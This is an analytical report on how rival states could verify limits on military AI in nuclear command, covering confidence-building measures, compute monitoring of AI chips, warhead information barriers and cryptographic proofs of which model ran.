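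Engineers would estimate the risk by working out how often a first error occurs and how likely each safeguard is to miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system invents one threat a year. Automatic checks miss one such error in 1,000, operators miss one in 200 of those that remain, and leaders order a launch in one in 100 of the cases that reach them:

*yearly risk = 0.001 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 1 in 20 million*

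If the operators trust the machine so much that they miss half the errors, the risk is 100 times higher:

*yearly risk = 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 in 200,000*

People take part in the decision in both cases, so both satisfy the usual promise, but only the first meets the limit. This is a strong argument that having a person present is not enough.

But the limit would be even harder for a rival to check. Nobody can confirm a risk of one in ten million a year by waiting to see what happens. A rival would have to examine the estimate for every safeguard, and Saltini and Pan concede that such methods handle human and organisational failures badly. Multiplying the estimates also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a leader may trust an alarm because the operators passed it on. The method is probably more useful to a government that wants to make its own system safer. Saltini and Pan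 argue that it would be worth trying even if it failed, because governments would learn that they could not put a reliable limit on the danger.

### Voluntary steps

States that cannot verify a promise can still take confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that such measures could come first.

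Notifications work best when the other side can check them. If Russia gives notice of a missile test, the United States can check by satellite whether the missile flies as described, and a warning officer has a harmless explanation for the flash of the launch. The United States could not check a notice that Russia had updated its warning software, but the notice would still give the two governments something to discuss.

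Hotlines let a government ask what has happened before it reacts. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentence each government used to announce the channel. The two sentences match closely, except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". Neither sentence specifies what counts as an incident.

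A hotline may also be less useful after an AI accident than after an ordinary one. Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Meserole's argument that governments calm such crises by exchanging evidence until they accept the same explanation. If an autonomous vessel rams a submarine and the vessel's owner cannot say why, the other government may not believe an honest "we don't know". The owner also could not promise that it would not happen again.

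Published doctrine and testing standards put a government's intentions on record. The American law for fiscal 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This gives members of Congress and officials inside the system a standard to cite if they think the military is ignoring it. The same wording would matter less in a country where nobody could safely complain. A published testing standard would be more informative if it stated, for example, how many false alarms operators must catch in drills, but an attacker might also learn from that figure how many they miss.

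Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a broader attempt to set norms. Horowitz credits it with starting to create shared expectations of responsible behaviour. It has no provision for states to inspect each other's systems, so it would mainly affect governments that already want to behave well and need a common standard.

Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow signed to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft. The new agreement would create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. The United States and China could build it on their existing talks about incidents at sea.

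Such a forum could allow a limited kind of checking. If an American drone came too close to a Chinese ship, each navy could compare the other's explanation with its own record of the drone's path. Over time, each would learn whether the other's explanations were reliable. Nuclear command would benefit much less, because American radar cannot detect a false alarm inside a Russian or Chinese bunker.

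### When a voluntary step is informative

A statement that costs nothing to make tells a rival little, since honest and dishonest governments can both make it. Political scientists use the term "costly signal" for an action that a dishonest government would find too expensive to copy. For the signal to separate the two kinds of government, the costs have to fall on either side of the benefit:

*cost to an honest state < benefit of being believed < cost to a dishonest state*

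Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a government. Every government will promise human control in a speech, because it loses nothing by doing so. Suppose a government could also rebuild its command system so that two officers in separate buildings must approve every launch order. A state that already meant to rely on people might lose 4 by rebuilding, mostly through spending on construction and staff. A state that secretly wanted automatic launch might lose 15, because it would also give up the speed it was after. Only the honest state would rebuild, because the other would lose more than the 10 it gained from being believed.

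A high price alone does not show which kind of state is paying it. If both kinds would pay 4 for an international conference on responsible AI, both would hold one, and their rivals could not use it to tell them apart.

The main objection is that software makes signals easy to fake. The dishonest state could put up the two buildings, post the officers and install a hidden program that bypasses them. It would keep its speed and lose only the 4, so the signal would no longer distinguish it from the honest state. A government could also announce a strict testing standard and ignore it, or turn automation off in peacetime and back on in a crisis.

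Physical steps are harder to fake than claims about software. If a state stored its warheads away from its missiles, no program could launch them within minutes. A rival could watch the storage sites for vehicles and, with the host's consent, inspect some of the missiles. Putting the warheads back on the missiles would take time and might be visible.

These steps are also risky for honest states that feel vulnerable. A government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike would find it dangerous to store the warheads separately, even if it had no interest in automation. Confidence in retaliation, which Horowitz expects to make states more careful with AI, would also make such steps easier to take. A government might therefore refuse because it is frightened rather than dishonest, and a rival that mistook its fear for dishonesty could respond in ways that frightened it more.

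## Monitoring computing power and proving compliance without revealing secrets

Inspectors can find and count the chips that software runs on more readily than the software itself, so most proposals for verifying agreements on AI start with compute, the hardware and operations used to train or run a model. Another approach, drawn from cryptography and decades of work on warhead inspections, would let a state prove a fact about a secret program without showing the program to anyone.

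### Why proposals start with chips

Training one of the largest models requires thousands of specialised chips for months. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, the chips many proposals use as a unit, draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, so they need a large building and a strong grid connection. Only a few companies can make such chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers what inspectors might count besides chips, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

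Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty on this basis. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about as much power as four electric kettles. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years:

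*time = 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ two years*

Any such threshold goes out of date because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Baker and colleagues think monitoring could be used to oversee the most advanced models for a while, but could not hold back a given capability indefinitely.

### Six ways to check how a state uses its chips

In this framework, an inspecting state has to establish four things: that the other side's declarations about its computing are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden ones. A state needs only one gap to cheat, so if inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would build a hidden data centre.

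Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

Secure boot, a feature built into chips, allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then sign a certificate recording the code and data that produced each model. Another feature, confidential computing, lets inspectors run an agreed test on a secret model and receive only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the developer Anthropic. These features give the most direct view of what a chip is doing, but the inspected state has to use chips that have them, and both sides have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. That trust would be premature, since Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and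 replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. A state could cheat by exploiting a flaw or by tampering with chips before they reached the data centre.

**Network taps** are separate devices that would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that analysts could look for traffic that did not fit the declared work. The inspected state would have to let the devices into its data centres and either leave the traffic unencrypted or share the encryption key. It would also want to take some apart to check for spying or sabotage equipment. Taps that cover all the traffic would require new designs for the hardware around the chips. Simpler taps cover only part of it, so a state could hide forbidden work in the rest.

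**Analog sensors.** Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Analysts would use the readings to estimate how much work the chips had done, compare that estimate with the declared total, and rerun random pieces of the declared work on a small cluster of computers guarded by both sides. Technicians could add the sensors to existing chips, but the methods are unfinished and imprecise. If the estimate for a site with 10,000 chips were accurate to within 5%, the operator could divert 500 of them within the margin of error. At the speed assumed above, those 500 would pass the draft treaty's upper threshold in just over three weeks.

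The other three layers, whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering, rely on people and could start much sooner. In a whistleblower programme, staff would see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly. In interviews, inspectors would ask staff about a narrow list of agreed topics and look for inconsistencies. Both need the inspected state's cooperation. Intelligence gathering does not, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from intelligence agencies. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a large project has many possible sources. A state could respond by using a small, carefully vetted group, which is getting easier as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

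Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. That is plausible for a commercial data centre, but less so for a nuclear programme, where staff already have security clearances and may face prison for talking. If each of the three personnel layers had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88%. But if all three depended on whether anyone in the same small group would talk, the combined chance would stay close to 50%. Verification would then depend more on the three technical layers, which Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could evade until much more research is done.

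### What compute monitoring misses in a nuclear force

The six-layer framework covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues note that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses, and a rough calculation shows how small. Suppose a drone's image-recognition program needs 100 billion operations to examine a picture and three times as many to learn from it. If engineers show it 100,000 pictures 100 times each, training takes:

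*3 × 10¹¹ operations × 10⁷ pictures = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations*

That is less than a three-thousandth of the draft treaty's lower threshold. One H100 could do the training in under an hour, and a good gaming computer could do it overnight. The university team that searched south-eastern China for air-defence sites took most of a day to train its network on 2017 hardware. A program that sorts radar echoes could be even smaller. To detect training on this scale, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary offices, universities and homes.

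Compute monitoring would be most useful for the large language models that a military staff might use for planning, because training one takes a conspicuous data centre. Running one takes much less hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests that ran a model with about 400 billion parameters on a server with eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored, so a headquarters could run a powerful planning model on equipment that fits in a cupboard.

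Baker and colleagues suggest a possible exception: if a developer encrypted every copy of a large model so that it worked only on chips with the right security features, inspectors might be able to account for all its uses, including small ones. But the armed forces would then have to accept a record of every use of their planning software.

A single data centre may also serve both civilian and military customers. Power meters, like satellite pictures, show little about whether its chips are training a shopping assistant or a program that finds submarines. To find out, inspectors would have to test the models or examine the training data, which again raises the trade-off between transparency and security.

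Panda and McKeon point out that people who apply nuclear lessons to AI often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, while arms control treaties let rivals check what each does with weapons it openly has. Counting chips resembles the IAEA's work, and Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the agency's. An American analyst studying Russia's early-warning software has an arms control problem, because Russia does not deny having the system and the analyst needs to find out how it behaves.

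| What a nuclear rival wants to know | What compute monitoring could show |
|---|---|
| Is the other side training a very large model? | Yes, if the data centre is known or spies find it |
| Is its total computing capacity growing? | Roughly, from chip sales, buildings and power use |
| Is a large model meant for military planning? | Only if inspectors can test it or see its training data |
| Has it trained new guidance, warning or decoy-sorting software? | No, because the training is too small to notice |
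| Which program is running in a command post, and can an officer overrule it? | No |

To answer the last two questions, a rival needs evidence about one particular program, but the owner wants to reveal nothing else about it. Warhead inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the Cold War.

### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the SS-20 missile from the SS-25 while the missile was inside a closed canister. This worked because neutrons from the warheads' plutonium pass through the canister, and the SS-20 carried three warheads while the SS-25 carried one. Because inspectors only needed to distinguish these two neutron patterns, a fairly crude detector was enough, and it revealed little about how the warheads worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that the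 measurement caused the host little disruption.

A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would need a finer measurement, because a state could present a fake for dismantling and keep the real one. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe a template method, in which inspectors obtain an object they have good reason to think is genuine, for example from a deployed weapon chosen at random, and compare later items with it. But a measurement detailed enough to expose a fake may also contain design secrets. American weapons laboratories therefore developed information barriers, devices that take the measurement and pass on only an agreed result, such as "match" or "no match".

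Both sides then have to trust the barrier. The host worries that it secretly stores data, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to report a match. A modern chip may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres wide, which are too small for X-ray imaging to check. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s. Kowitt and colleagues avoided computers altogether and built a barrier from about 500 simple electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, each around a centimetre in size. Either side could X-ray them or take a sample apart. The device works like this:

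1. A generator fires a pulse of neutrons at the object.
2. Faster neutrons reach the detector on the far side sooner, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy.
3. Different forms of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies, so each removes neutrons that would have arrived at particular times.
4. The circuit blocks the detector's signal except during time windows that the two sides have agreed on.
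5. A row of lights shows how many neutrons arrived in each window.

Only 15 of the parts carry the detector's raw signal. As further protection, the host places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The foil affects the template and the tested object equally, so inspectors can still compare them but cannot infer the object's composition from the counts.

In a test at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, repeated counts from highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real weapon part, agreed with one another and differed from those for depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. This is good evidence that the principle works, although the researchers tested metal plates rather than warheads. They leave open how to catch someone who swaps a part at the factory and how to check the detector, cables and neutron generator. A group at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has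 built on the same line of research, so specialists in at least two of the three countries are already working on it.

#### Encrypted warhead records

A treaty covering thousands of warheads would also need records of where they are. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, proposes giving each warhead a "passport" made of commitments, which are short codes calculated from records. After handing over the codes, the host can keep the records secret but cannot alter them unnoticed.

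Whenever a warhead moved or changed status, the host would send a new commitment linked to the previous one, along with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof could show, for example, that a warhead had moved from one permitted site to another without naming either. The rival could later challenge an entry and require the host to reveal its contents. The system could cover Russia's shorter-range warheads, which New START did not limit and which the United States estimates at between 1,000 and 2,000.

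Russian and American officials might each distrust the other country's method of calculating the codes. Perry's system combines both countries' standards, so it stays secure if only one fails. The choice of cryptography has mattered more since 5 December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The passport system is still a prototype, which its developers demonstrated to the State Department in 2023.

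The proofs can show that the records follow the rules even if the records are false. Perry argues that neither government would want to keep a false set of records, because mistakes could lead to lost weapons and foreign spies might notice the discrepancies. That is a good reason to doubt that a government would falsify its whole inventory, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would hide ten warheads. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites and compare the weapons with their records.

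### Proving which model ran

A government could seal an AI model in the same way. It would give its rival a commitment to the model's weights, and could later prove, without revealing the weights, that the sealed model had produced a certain output from a certain input. Sealing the model would help with a basic weakness of software inspections, which is that a host can show inspectors one program and use another.

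Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. zkLLM, a 2024 method, needed 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds for the commitment, according to *DiFR* (2025). At that speed, 100,000 proofs would take one processor about 930 days, excluding the commitments.

Anthropic's FlashProve, from 2026, is much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that on a single H100 it gets through about 111 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, working in windows of 1,024 tokens. With one proof for each window, 100,000 proofs would take about 11 processor-days:

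*100,000 × 1,024 ÷ 111 ≈ 920,000 seconds ≈ 11 days*

The model in that test has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion per token, so the work per token is similar to that of the older 13-billion-parameter model. The two tests used different hardware and lengths of text, so the improvement of almost 90 times is approximate.

FlashProve also keeps the weights hidden, which some of its competitors do not. Solberg's own system, Sable, proved a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, but about 20,000 of its proofs would together reveal a secret model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes a few thousandths of a second, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. It saves time by opening only a small part of the calculation, and each proof includes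 the weights from that part. A military owner would probably reject both systems because they expose weights.

Song reports that even FlashProve takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the same text. That is too slow for a warning officer to wait for a proof before seeing the radar results, but the proof could follow hours later. A radar-sorting program may also be thousands of times smaller than these language models, so proofs about it should be much quicker. Compute monitoring misses small models, but proofs about them require the least computation, so the two methods could complement each other.

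#### What a proof leaves out

These proofs usually describe a slightly different program from the one normally used. AI chips calculate with rounded decimals, and the last digits can change with the order in which a chip adds the numbers. A proof requires exact arithmetic, so developers convert the model to whole numbers. When Solberg did this, the converted model's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time on a standard set of texts. Its score on school-style exam questions fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%. A warning centre would have to run the converted version for the proof to apply to the program it relies on.

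Song tries to avoid the conversion by spot-checking random pieces of the original calculation. It is the same idea as counting the warheads on a few missiles chosen at random, but a dishonest owner can quietly try again until it gets a lucky sample. If half the pieces are wrong, 105 random checks will miss all of them with a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁵. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which still leaves less than one chance in 2⁴⁰ of getting away with it:

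*2⁶⁴ × (½)¹⁰⁵ = 1 ÷ 2⁴¹*

Under the default settings, an owner could get just under half the pieces of the calculation wrong every time and still pass. These checks would catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model to save money, but not a government that changes only the step that decides whether an alarm sounds. Lowering the limit to one piece in ten would require more than six times as many checks.

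Song's proof also does not show which chip did the work, so a second, undeclared program could be running next to the sealed one. None of these proofs would show that the input came from a real radar, or that an officer read the output before acting on it.

Proofs about training have similar gaps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate of a training outcome that takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce. It is quick because it checks one evaluation of the model instead of every training step, so it does not show how the developers reached the result.

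In a nuclear force, such proofs would probably be most useful after a false alarm. A state that had given its rival a commitment in peacetime could show that the sealed program had classified a particular set of sensor readings as an attack, which would support its claim that the alert was an accident. The rival would still have to judge whether the readings were genuine, perhaps by comparing them with its own satellite data from the same moment.

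### Testing the tools before there is a treaty

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it had never entered into force, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two sides compared measurements from seismometers with those from a cable that ran down a hole near the bomb. They calculated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules, including on-site measurements of this kind.

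The Group of Scientific Experts worked more slowly. It first met in Geneva in 1976 to design a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, and for much of the next two decades no government was negotiating a complete ban. The group still ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which countries exchanged seismic recordings. When talks on a ban opened in 1994, diplomats could use methods that scientists from many countries had already tried together.

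Nothing comparable exists for military AI. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the research problems they listed were getting little or no attention. One of the few exceptions was a set of grants worth $4.1 million for devices that would monitor AI chips. Interest has grown since, and speakers at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on verifying AI development, covered zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and analog sensors. But a research workshop does not let Russian, Chinese and American weapons specialists test each other's equipment.

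Panda and McKeon proposed an expert exchange on verification in September 2026. They want nuclear verification experts and people who build tools for AI to work together now, even if a political opening looks unlikely. Baker and colleagues sensibly suggest that engineers build pilot versions and skilled attackers then try to defeat them before manufacturing starts.

A first joint exercise could be much simpler than the one in 1988. Each side could train a harmless radar classifier on public data, seal it with a cryptographic commitment and prove that the sealed model produced certain outputs, while the other side tried to steal the weights or detect a secretly substituted model. Neither government would have to reveal anything about its nuclear forces, and both would learn how often the methods fail. The exercise would not show whether either government would allow the same tools near its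 real warning system. Panda and McKeon argue that political obstacles have held back nuclear verification more than technical ones, and the experts in Geneva waited 18 years for the negotiations that used their work.
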